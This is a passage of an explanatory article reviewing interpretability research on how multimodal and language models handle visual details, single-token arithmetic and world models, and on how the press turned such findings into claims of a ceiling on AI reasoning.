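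The MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns) benchmark, built from these pairs, has 150 pairs of images and 300 questions. A model scores a point only if it answers the question correctly for both images in a pair, so guessing gives 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. LLaVA-1.5, an open multimodal model that uses CLIP's encoder, scored 24.7%. Only GPT-4V and Gemini scored better than guessing, and GPT-4V was more than 50 percentage points behind people.

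Tong and colleagues also tested whether larger versions of CLIP would do better. They sorted the differences into nine types, such as orientation, quantity and viewpoint. In a test called MMVP-VLM, ten CLIP-type models with between 428 million and 5 billion parameters had to match images to short descriptions. OpenAI's original scored about 20%, the largest model 33.3%, and the best, with just under a billion parameters, 39.3%. More data and parameters helped with only two of the nine types: colour and appearance, and state and condition. The researchers concluded that "scaling alone does not rectify the inherent deficiencies in CLIP models".

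"Eyes Wide Shut? Exploring the Visual Shortcomings of Multimodal LLMs" found that LLaVA-1.5 tended to fail on the same types of detail as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7. The paper inferred that CLIP's encoder overlooked crucial details and so could be a bottleneck for multimodal models. Adding DINOv2's output to LLaVA-1.5 raised its MMVP score from 24.7% to 28.0%. This fits the explanation, but the gain is small.

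### The same encoder in a different model

Two embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.95 can still be easy to tell apart. Suppose an encoder describes each image with two numbers. The first is 10 for any picture of a dog on grass, and the second is 1 if the dog faces left and −1 if it faces right. The embeddings for the two directions are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine similarity is (100 − 1) / 101, or about 0.98. Anything that reads the second number can tell the images apart every time. The similarity is high because the images have a lot in common, but it doesn't measure whether the remaining difference is easy to read.

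*Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) tested this possibility with real models. It compared CLIP with three multimodal language models that used CLIP's image encoder, with its weights kept frozen during training. Each model had to match two images to two captions, and scored only if it got both right. CLIP chose the caption whose embedding was most similar to the image's. The language models were asked whether the image showed what the caption described, and the researchers used the probability each model gave to "Yes".

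Some of the images came from What'sUp, a benchmark of photographs showing the same objects in different arrangements, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate. The table shows the percentage of pairs that CLIP and two of the language models matched correctly.

| Test | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaMA-3-V 8B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 1.9 | 93.2 | 96.1 | 25 |
| On or under | 23.3 | 52.4 | 64.1 | 25 |
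| In front or behind | 7.8 | 52.9 | 47.1 | 25 |
| MMVP | 14.0 | 36.0 | 50.0 | 25 |
| MMVP-VLM | 20.7 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 25 |

CLIP matched 49.0% of the individual left-or-right images but only 1.9% of the pairs, as we would expect if it nearly always chose the same caption for both images in a pair. The language models did much better, so the encoder's output must have distinguished left from right.

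Part of the explanation is that CLIP and the language models use different parts of the encoder's output. The encoder produces a summary vector for the whole image and a separate vector for each of 576 patches. CLIP compares captions with the summary vector alone, and Tong and colleagues also used that vector to measure similarity. LLaVA-1.5 uses the patch vectors. When Li, Koh and Du trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 that received only the summary vector, it matched 8.7% of the left-or-right pairs, compared with 68.9% for a similarly trained version that received the patch vectors. Tong and colleagues may therefore have been right that the summary vector captures this detail poorly, but the multimodal models whose errors they wanted to explain did not depend on that vector.

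Even the summary embeddings that CLIP compares can contain information that doesn't show up in how it matches images with text. Some researchers had suggested that CLIP treats an image as an unordered list of features, such as "red", "green", "cube" and "sphere". Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, trained linear classifiers on CLIP's image embeddings to detect an object with an unusual combination of features, such as a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. An unordered list would be the same with or without that object. The classifiers were more than 80% accurate in scenes of up to 35 objects, so the embeddings recorded which colour belonged to which shape.

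Li, Koh and Du also tried to repair CLIP. When they trained it on LLaVA-1.5's data with the image encoder frozen, its left-or-right score was still only 1.9%. Using the image patches along with their positions raised the score to 22.3%, still below chance. A stronger text encoder did not help.

They had more success when they converted LLaVA-1.5 into a model that works like CLIP, producing one embedding for the image and comparing it with captions by cosine similarity. The converted model matched 95.1% of the left-or-right pairs when the prompt included the question while the model was processing the image, and none when it didn't. A single embedding can therefore hold the relevant detail, and cosine similarity can detect it, if the prompt indicates which detail matters when the model forms the embedding. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* similarly warns that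 the distribution of cosine similarities is not a reliable sign that CLIP's embeddings are poorly suited to comparing images with each other.

The claim that CLIP's encoder discards these details was wrong about the model it described, most clearly for left and right, but it may still be true of other details. LLaMA-3-V's 50.0% on MMVP is double the score expected from guessing but far below human accuracy. These results come from models released by 2024, so they don't show how well current systems do. Li, Koh and Du's version of the test used captions instead of questions, so their scores are only roughly comparable with the original ones.

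Some of the remaining errors probably come from how the language model uses the image. Li, Koh and Du improved LLaVA-1.5's performance by 6% without changing the encoder, by giving visual information more weight when the model generates answers. Further training can also improve the encoder. Ma and colleagues (2025), in *GenHancer*, used image-generating models to train CLIP to capture finer detail, and their version of OpenAI's CLIP beat earlier methods by 6.0% on MMVP-VLM. They called CLIP's visual shortcomings "inherent", although their method reduced them without replacing the encoder.

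## Arithmetic by heuristics: what was found inside the models

Llama 3 has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so "226 − 68 =" reaches the model as four tokens, and the model can give the answer, 158, as a single token after one forward pass. The token for 226 doesn't show its digits, so the model can't directly apply the right-to-left, digit-by-digit method that children learn. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated what the model does instead in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*.

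Nikankin and colleagues investigated whether language models learn a general procedure for arithmetic or memorise examples. They concluded that the models instead combine many simple rules, each of which narrows down the answer a little. They called this a "bag of heuristics".

### From four tokens to one answer

The study covered Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two older models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which have 6 to 7 billion. Each prompt consisted of a number from 0 to 300, one of the four basic operators, a second number and an equals sign. The researchers kept only prompts that the model completed correctly and whose answer was a single token. For each operator, they used 100 prompts to find the circuit and another 100 to test it.

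They found the circuit by activation patching, for example by replacing the output of one attention head or MLP layer on "226 − 68 =" with its output on "21 + 17 =". They measured the effect as

E = ½ [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ]

where P is the probability of an answer before the replacement and P* the probability after it. If the replacement doubles the probability of 38 from 1% to 2% and halves that of 158 from 80% to 40%, both terms equal 1, and so does E. A high average across many prompts marks a component as important.

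In Llama3-8B, the first MLP layer adds information about each number at that number's position. One of its neurons responds to numbers that end in 8. Attention heads then copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the equals sign, which is the last position, with a separate head for each. MLP layers in the second half of the model use this information to produce the answer. Linear probes could read the answer accurately only at the last position, from layer 16 of 32 onwards, which fits this account.

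The circuits' faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four operators. It was lowest for multiplication, at 0.90, even though that circuit included 20 attention heads and the others included 6 each.

### Neurons for ranges and remainders

Nikankin and colleagues patched individual neurons and found that, for each operator, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness, or about 3,200 across 16 layers.

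The researchers then recorded when each of these neurons was active across all pairs of numbers. One neuron in layer 24 responded strongly to subtractions whose answer was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of those numbers. Other neurons followed different patterns:

| Type of heuristic | Example of what activates the neuron |
|---|---|
| Range | The answer is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The second number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 |
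| Digit pattern | The answer has 6 as its tens digit |
| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same, so subtracting them gives 0 |
| Several results | The answer to a division is 4, 5 or 7 |

To label a neuron automatically, the researchers listed all k prompts that fitted a rule and the k prompts to which the neuron contributed most. They labeled the neuron with that rule if the lists overlapped by more than 60%. By this test, 91% of the important neurons implemented at least one heuristic. A neuron could receive a label even if nearly 40% of the prompts to which it contributed most broke the rule.

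A simplified calculation shows how such neurons could pick out 158. Suppose three neurons respond to "226 − 68 =". The first adds one point to every number from 150 to 180, the second to every number ending in 8, and the third to every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

| Candidate | From 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 after division by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
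| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 178 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 248 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only 158 gets all three points, although no single neuron identifies it. In the real model, many more neurons contribute, and their contributions differ in size. Some don't favour particular answers. For example, a neuron that responds when the first number is even may provide information that later layers use.

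### Removing the heuristics

If these neurons produce the answers, disabling them should cause errors on the prompts that fit their rules. Nikankin and colleagues first disabled all the neurons with a given label. They tested each label on 100 prompts that fitted the rule and 100 that didn't, all of which the model had previously answered correctly. Average accuracy on the fitting prompts started at 95% and dropped by 29%. For most heuristics, the drop was smaller on the other prompts.

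The model still answered most of the fitting prompts correctly, which makes sense if each answer depends on several heuristics. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore disabled neurons from all the heuristics that applied to a given prompt. For "226 − 68 =", these could include neurons for even first numbers and neurons for answers between 150 and 180. Accuracy fell much further than when they disabled the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply.

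The researchers also compared 50 correct completions with 50 incorrect ones to find out why the model made mistakes. The incorrect ones had more applicable heuristic neurons on average, so a shortage of heuristics did not explain the mistakes. But those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. Some did not activate on every prompt that fitted their rule, and others only weakly favoured the right answer.

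### The limit that the researchers drew

Nikankin and colleagues wrote that improving models' mathematical abilities "may require fundamental changes to training and architectures" rather than techniques applied after training, such as activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

They based part of their reasoning on saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training. Heuristics already explained most of the model's arithmetic in the earliest version they analysed, saved 23,000 steps into a 143,000-step training run. In every version, accuracy fell close to zero when they disabled 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics applied to the problem, so they found no sign of a competing method that the heuristics later replaced. They suggested that models might overfit to simple strategies learned early, and left open whether regularisation,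 which discourages overfitting, would help.

The claim concerns training methods and architectures, but the evidence comes from four trained models and the history of one of them. These models also differed greatly in accuracy:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |
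| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |

The older models' division scores are less impressive than they look, because half of the problems have the answer 0. Heuristics explained the correct answers of all four models, yet accuracy on subtraction ranged from 4% to 99%. Relying on heuristics therefore doesn't hold a model to a particular level of accuracy within this range of numbers. Nikankin and colleagues suggested that Llama3-70B's greater size and more modern training had produced a more sophisticated set of heuristics. Their analysis of mistakes also suggests that a model could improve by strengthening the support for right answers, without changing its method.

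These accuracy figures can't refute the claim for larger numbers, because every answer was a single token. A collection of rules might work for all numbers up to 1,000 and still be useless for larger ones.

Nikankin and colleagues also warned that their conclusion might not apply to models that, unlike the four they studied, give each digit its own token. People can add numbers of any length because they can separate the digits, and a model with single-digit tokens receives its numbers already separated.

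### Long and short waves

A few months earlier, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had described a more regular mechanism. Fourier features are the same kind of wave-like pattern that Kadlčík and colleagues' probe reads from number embeddings.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260. They trained it on 80% of the pairs, and it scored 99.74% on a final test using a held-out 10%. To follow its calculations, they converted the output of individual layers into scores for each possible answer. For the prompt "Put together 15 and 93", some layers gave higher scores to numbers close to 108. Others gave higher scores to every even number, or to every number ending in 8.

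A wave with a period of 2 peaks at every second number, so it can distinguish even from odd. A wave with a period of 10 can identify the last digit. A wave with a period of 520, which covers the model's range of single-token numbers, has a single peak that is too broad to separate 108 from 107. The sum of the five strongest waves was highest at 108.

To test the waves' roles, the researchers filtered the long or short ones out of the attention layers, the MLP layers or both. The table shows the model's accuracy after each test.

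| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without the long waves in its MLP layers, the model often got the last digit right but missed the answer by 10, 50 or 100. Without the short waves in its attention layers, its errors were smaller than 6. The long waves therefore supply the approximate size of the answer, and the short ones supply the detail.

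The waves came from pre-training on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on sums alone, starting from random weights, it developed no short waves and reached 94.44% accuracy. The much smaller GPT-2 small reached only 53.95% from random weights, but scored 100% in all five runs when they gave it number embeddings from a pre-trained model and kept those fixed. Better number embeddings were enough to remove failures that a researcher who had seen only the first version of GPT-2 small could have attributed to its size or architecture.

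### The helix and the Clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, went further and argued that models add by a recognisable algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They proposed that a model represents a number a as

helix(a) = C · B(a)ᵀ

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

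with the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a matrix that converts these nine values into the model's activations. Each pair of cosine and sine values places the number on a circle, like the hand of a clock. The first term, a, grows steadily, which stretches the circles into a spiral.

The researchers fitted this formula to GPT-J's activations and used patching to test whether the fit captured the information the model uses. When they changed one number in a sum, inserting the original number's full activations raised the score of the original answer by up to 8.34. Inserting only the helix fit raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the nine directions in which the activations varied most and 3.09 for a polynomial fit. Helices fitted to shuffled numbers had no such effect.

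They called the method of addition the "Clock" algorithm, after similar mechanisms that other researchers had found in small transformers trained on modular addition. In GPT-J it has four steps:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
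4. MLP layers 19 to 27 and a few attention heads convert that helix into scores for the possible answers.

On the circle with period 10, each step of 1 moves the hand by 36°. For 36 + 59, the first hand points to 216° (the 6) and the second to 324° (the 9). These angles add up to 540°, or one and a half turns, so the new hand points to 180°, the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, the hands point to 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95.

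The model stores cosines and sines instead of angles, so it can't simply add the angles. It could use the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

For the last digits 6 and 9, this gives (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59) ≈ −1, the cosine of 180°. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that models use identities of this kind, but they could not isolate the calculation. They showed that the earlier MLP layers mainly read the helices for a and b, and the later ones mainly the helix for a + b. How the MLP layers produce the helix for a + b from those for a and b remains unexplained.

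The evidence was weaker for Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for a + b captured less of what drove the answer. The researchers thought this model probably used modified algorithms. In GPT-J, the helix did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation on three other tasks, including dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5. The Clock is therefore an account of adding small numbers, and its best support comes from one model.

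Prompting also affected how capable the models appeared. Kantamneni and Tegmark got significantly better results when they added instructions than when they gave the models bare sums. With "Output ONLY a number" in front of the sum, GPT-J scored 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. Nikankin and colleagues had recorded 23% and 30% for the same models on bare sums, but they used numbers up to 300, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the instruction.

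### Tracing a sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined addition with a different method. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) introduced the method on an 18-layer model. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

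Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. The replacement model built with this transcoder keeps the original's attention patterns for each prompt and includes error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce.

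The researchers use the replacement model to calculate how strongly each active feature influences the others and the output. They draw these influences as an attribution graph, remove the weak ones and group features with similar meanings. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so they test it on that model. If the graph indicates that one group of features activates another, suppressing the first should weaken the second and change the output accordingly.

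For sums such as 36 + 59, the researchers found two pathways, which later work describes as coarse and fine-grained processing of numbers. The coarse pathway can estimate from the rough size of both numbers that the answer is in the nineties. The fine-grained pathway can determine from the final digits, 6 and 9, that the answer ends in 5. Only one of any ten consecutive numbers ends in 5, so a sufficiently accurate estimate and the last digit together give 95 without an explicit carry.

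This division resembles the one between long and short waves in GPT-2-XL. However, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs from their tracing method provided satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their examples as proof that a mechanism exists in certain contexts. The addition result therefore shows one way the model adds, and there may be others.

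### One mechanism or two?

Nikankin and colleagues wrote that models use no robust algorithm for arithmetic, but Kantamneni and Tegmark identified an algorithm that they said models do use. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement.

For addition, the two accounts may describe much the same neurons. Consider a simplified neuron that outputs nothing when its input is negative, and let s be the sum a + b. Suppose that its input is

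cos(2π(s − 5)/10) − 0.9

If s ends in 5, the cosine is 1 and the input is 0.1, so the neuron is active. If s ends in 4 or 6, the cosine is about 0.81 and the input is already negative. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe this neuron as reading the period-10 circle, while Nikankin and colleagues would label it a heuristic for answers that end in 5.

The same construction can make a neuron respond to a range of sums. With a period of 100 and a peak at 95, the neuron is active for sums from 88 to 102. It is also active for sums from 188 upwards, so distinguishing 95 from 195 requires other information, which the helix's steadily growing term can supply.

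Measurements of GPT-J support this reading. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that about 1% of its neurons were enough to answer 80% of the prompts. They modelled these neurons' inputs as combinations of waves in a, b and a + b, which preserved roughly 75% of the performance achieved with the real inputs. The waves' most common periods were 2, 5, 10 and 100, which match remainders, last digits and broad ranges.

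But Fourier features don't account for all the heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues also labelled neurons by remainders after division by numbers such as 7, 11 and 13, which don't match any of the helix's periods. They regard Fourier features as only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark noted that some of the neurons found in Llama3-8B behaved differently from those in GPT-J. The two accounts fit together best for addition in GPT-J. For Llama 3, and for multiplication and division, it is still unclear whether the heuristics are parts of a larger procedure.

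Finding simple rules in individual neurons can't settle whether a model has a general method of addition. Each logic gate in a pocket calculator also responds to a simple pattern in a few bits, yet together the gates carry out such a method. To show that a model has no general method, researchers would have to examine how its neurons work together, including the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate.

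### What each account predicts for unseen numbers

People expect a method called a heuristic to fail on unfamiliar problems, and one called an algorithm to keep working. For these models, whether to expect failure depends on what is new about the problem.

Both accounts predict that a model can add a new pair of familiar numbers. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180 can respond to any pair with such an answer, and the Clock can combine any two helices. A memorised table of sums would fail on a new pair. GPT-2-XL's 99.74% on held-out pairs is therefore evidence against pure memorisation, but it doesn't favour either account. Zhou and colleagues split the pairs at random, so answers of every size were also common in training.

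A stronger test would leave out of training all sums with answers between 150 and 180. If the model needs a separate neuron for that range, it should misjudge the size of those answers, though it might still get the last digit right. A model using the Clock could still combine the two helices, but it would also need to have learned how to convert the result into the tokens for those answers.

The Clock could also fail on larger numbers, because an algorithm that works on one representation may not work on another. In GPT-J, the main direction of variation between numbers jumps at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark limited their study to two-digit numbers partly for this reason.

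Numbers that span several tokens are a different problem, because the model has to combine the tokens of each number and write the answer over several passes. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Gemma-2-9B, for example, has a separate token for each digit and so needs additional algorithms to assemble them. None of these accounts of single-token arithmetic explains how a model would multiply two twenty-digit numbers, or shows that it can't.

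Models' errors also fit both accounts. When GPT-J gave a wrong number for a sum, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. If the low answers came from a failure to carry, they should be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference. They attributed the errors to the final step, in which the period-10 wave also gives high scores to numbers 10 above and 10 below the correct answer. Heuristic neurons for the last digit would cause the same errors if those for the range were too weak. An algorithm can be unreliable when it runs on imprecise representations, so imperfect accuracy is not evidence that a model has no algorithm.

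### Symbols, words and code

Rai and colleagues found that a circuit for one version of a task often fails to carry over to another. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this for arithmetic in three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems.

For each format, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer and looked for neurons that ranked highly in all three. The overlap was greatest when they kept about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and it declined as they added neurons with weaker effects. This suggests that the formats share a core set of neurons, while the neurons with weaker effects are more specific to one format.

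In Llama-3-8B, 100 to 500 of the shared neurons per layer were enough to bring addition and subtraction close to the full model's performance, as long as the attention heads and earlier layers remained intact. Performance fell quickly when these neurons were disabled, while disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect.

The researchers then took calculations that the model got right when they were written as code or as a word problem but wrong when they were written in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues concluded that the model mostly fails because it activates the shared neurons differently, not because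 it uses a different circuit.

The transfer may have produced part of this recovery simply by inserting a finished or nearly finished answer into the failed run. The copied activations came from layer 16 onwards, and a probe could already read the answer in more than half of cases at layer 19. The transfer shows that these neurons control the output, but the original fault could lie earlier, for instance in how attention heads bring the numbers to the last position. Naganna and colleagues cite a study in which the attention connections that do this for plain sums failed on word problems and code.

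The shared neurons did not always have the same role either. On average, only 30.6% received exactly the same set of heuristic labels in all three formats. This measure is strict, because a neuron can have several labels and a single difference counts as a mismatch. When the researchers instead divided the number of labels common to all three formats by the number of distinct labels across them, the average was 0.64, well above chance.

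The format made a large difference to accuracy. The table shows the percentage of 2,520 multiplications that each model got right with no solved examples in the prompt. All the multiplications had single-token answers.

| Model | Symbols | Python code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

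The smallest model did almost as well with code as the largest did with symbols. It failed on nearly four out of five multiplications written in symbols, but could complete most of those in another format. A researcher who tested it only with symbols, as Nikankin and colleagues tested their models, would have missed that ability.

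## From heuristics to a ceiling on reasoning: the inference and the later record

The general press soon presented findings like these as evidence of a limit on AI as a whole. In an April 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article, *We Now Know How AI ‘Thinks’—and It’s Barely Thinking at All*, Christopher Mims wrote that researchers' work suggested "something fundamentally limiting about the underlying architecture of today's AI models". In his account, models learn an enormous number of rules of thumb, while people and animals build "world models" of how things work, including cause and effect. Without a world model, a system struggles when a task differs even slightly from its training. Mims added that different companies' models were converging on a level of performance that "might be plateauing".

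*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this general view to Blockhead, a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. Blockhead seems intelligent but only looks up its replies in an enormous table. On the sceptical view, language models are more flexible than Blockhead but still depend on shallow correlations.

### Rules of thumb in Othello

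Mims cited essays by Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, she describes world models as compressed models that capture causes and can simulate what will happen. Older AI systems often learned shortcuts instead. One network trained to recognise skin cancer treated a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy, because rulers appeared more often next to malignant lesions.

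Mitchell borrows a scale from the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas, who ranks models by the questions they can answer. A look-up table contains only memorised answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, and an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. A simulator can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier. A network might therefore have a world model in one sense but not in another.

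In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell (2025) applied this to Othello-GPT. Linear probes and edits by Nanda and colleagues had persuaded her that the model represents the board and uses this representation to choose moves. But a later post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, 2024), suggested that the model works out the board using many local rules.

Under one rule, if a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, the model shifts its estimate of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is a mistake if B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers have to correct it. The team also found 610 neurons that each almost perfectly detected board patterns that make one particular move legal.

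*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* is an interim report. The team could not rule out that Othello-GPT also uses a single short algorithm. They warned that the model may not be representative of language models, because it is large enough for its task to memorise many rules.

Commenters on the post pointed out that the architecture may favour such a solution. Replaying a game move by move takes up to 60 sequential steps, but the model has only eight layers, so it has to check many conditions in parallel. One commenter argued that an exact parallel procedure could look just like this.

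Mitchell was similarly cautious. She concluded that strong evidence for abstract world models in language models was still lacking, but she did not claim that the architecture can't produce them. She wrote that if the team's conjecture was correct, Othello-GPT's representation was too specific to adapt easily to a 10-by-10 board. She considered large language models much less brittle than older systems, but wrote that their remaining brittleness was "possibly due to a similar reliance on bags of heuristics". She suggested that people form abstract models because their memory, speed and energy are limited, and that similar constraints might help machines do so too.

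### A taxi driver's map of Manhattan

Mims's main example was a model trained on taxi routes. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers on sequences that gave a start, a destination and the turns between them. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and some from random walks. Between 96% and 99% of the routes the models produced for new pairs of places were valid.

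Vafa and colleagues wanted a stricter test than whether a model's next turn is legal. They showed how easy that test can be to pass with a version of Connect Four on a grid 1,000 rows high. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns rarely fill up. Only longer sequences of moves can show whether a model distinguishes one board from another.

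One of their measures, sequence compression, compares two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a model with a perfect map would accept the same ones after each and score 1. They also tested detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one. The table shows the results, along with the accuracy of a linear probe that read the taxi's location from the model's activations.

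| Training routes | Probe accuracy | Compression | Valid routes, no detours | 1% chance of a detour per turn | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 97% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from the routes that the random-walks model generated. The map contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. For comparison, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's representation of the city was incoherent, rather than accurate with a few errors.

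The model had a 1% chance of being forced to take a detour at each turn. Mims described this incorrectly, writing that performance plummeted when the team blocked 1% of the roads. The shortest routes in the training data averaged roughly 40 turns, and the chance of at least one detour in 40 turns is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about a third. Nearly a third of the routes failed, so a single detour was probably enough to make most routes fail. The strange map in the paper came from a different model, the random-walks model, which handled the same detours almost perfectly.

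### The map inside the model

The reconstructed map was based on the model's outputs, not its activations. The probe had already suggested that the random-walks model tracked its location well.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) averaged that model's activations at each intersection and subtracted the overall average. At layer 18, the resulting vectors identified the taxi's location with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

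To find out whether the model used this information, the researchers edited its activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection, one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the model then chose the right move for the new location. It never did so without the edit, and only 8% of the time when the researchers used random intersections. In another test, they inserted the vector for an intersection and gave the model a move. The vector for the correct next intersection became the most active for 76.6% of streets and among the top five for 93.3%.

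The researchers instead traced the illegal moves to the model sometimes losing track of where it is. It stores thousands of intersections in a small part of its activation space, where their signals interfere with each other. When a long ride is still far from its destination, which was very rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the signal for a wrong one can dominate. Strengthening the correct signal after every move partly fixed the problem. The share of rides without illegal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success in a severe detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

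The claim that the random-walks model had an incoherent map was therefore wrong. It was closer to the truth for the models that failed on detours. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy in the model trained on shortest routes, and 17.1% in the one trained with altered distances. The altered-distances model had the same architecture and size as the random-walks model, so the difference between those two came from the training data.

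Othello models show the same dependence on training data. Vafa and colleagues tested one model trained on championship games and another trained on randomly generated ones. When forced to take detours, the first model failed immediately, but the second still played near-perfect games. jylin04's team found its bag of heuristics in a model of the second kind, so a model can rely on heuristics without being brittle in this way.

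### From brittle models to a general ceiling

Vafa and colleagues claimed that incoherent world models make systems fragile when a task changes slightly, but did not claim that transformers can't learn coherent ones. They cited a proof by Liu and colleagues that transformers with few layers can, in theory, represent any finite automaton, a system with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. The map of Manhattan in the Vafa study is such a system, so the architecture itself does not rule out a correct map.

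Nikankin and colleagues came closest to claiming a limit on architecture among the researchers whose work lay behind this debate. They wrote that better arithmetic might require fundamental changes to training and architectures. Mims extended the limit from arithmetic and narrow models to AI in general. He also proposed that heuristics could explain why models are so large and need so much data, and why their performance might be levelling off. He gave no measurements of a plateau, and he acknowledged that models were getting better at mathematics and that research into their limits could help improve them.

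Others had already argued that models had a ceiling, without evidence from inside the models. Mitchell quotes Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". Mims's article presented interpretability research as support for such a view.

### Multiplication by number of digits

Small models remain poor at multiplication when they can't write out the steps. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five open models, with up to about 3 billion parameters, on prompts that contained only a multiplication and an equals sign. The models could write at most ten tokens, enough for an answer but not for a long calculation. Gemma-4-E2B answered correctly on 40% of problems with two two-digit numbers, 2.6% with two three-digit numbers, and 0.8% with a three-digit and a four-digit number. Qwen3.5-2B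 got 26.5% right with two three-digit numbers.

The Qwen and Gemma models split numbers into single digits, and the Llama model uses tokens of up to three digits, so most direct answers still take several forward passes. The test is therefore less strict than the single-token arithmetic that Nikankin and colleagues studied, although many of its numbers are larger.

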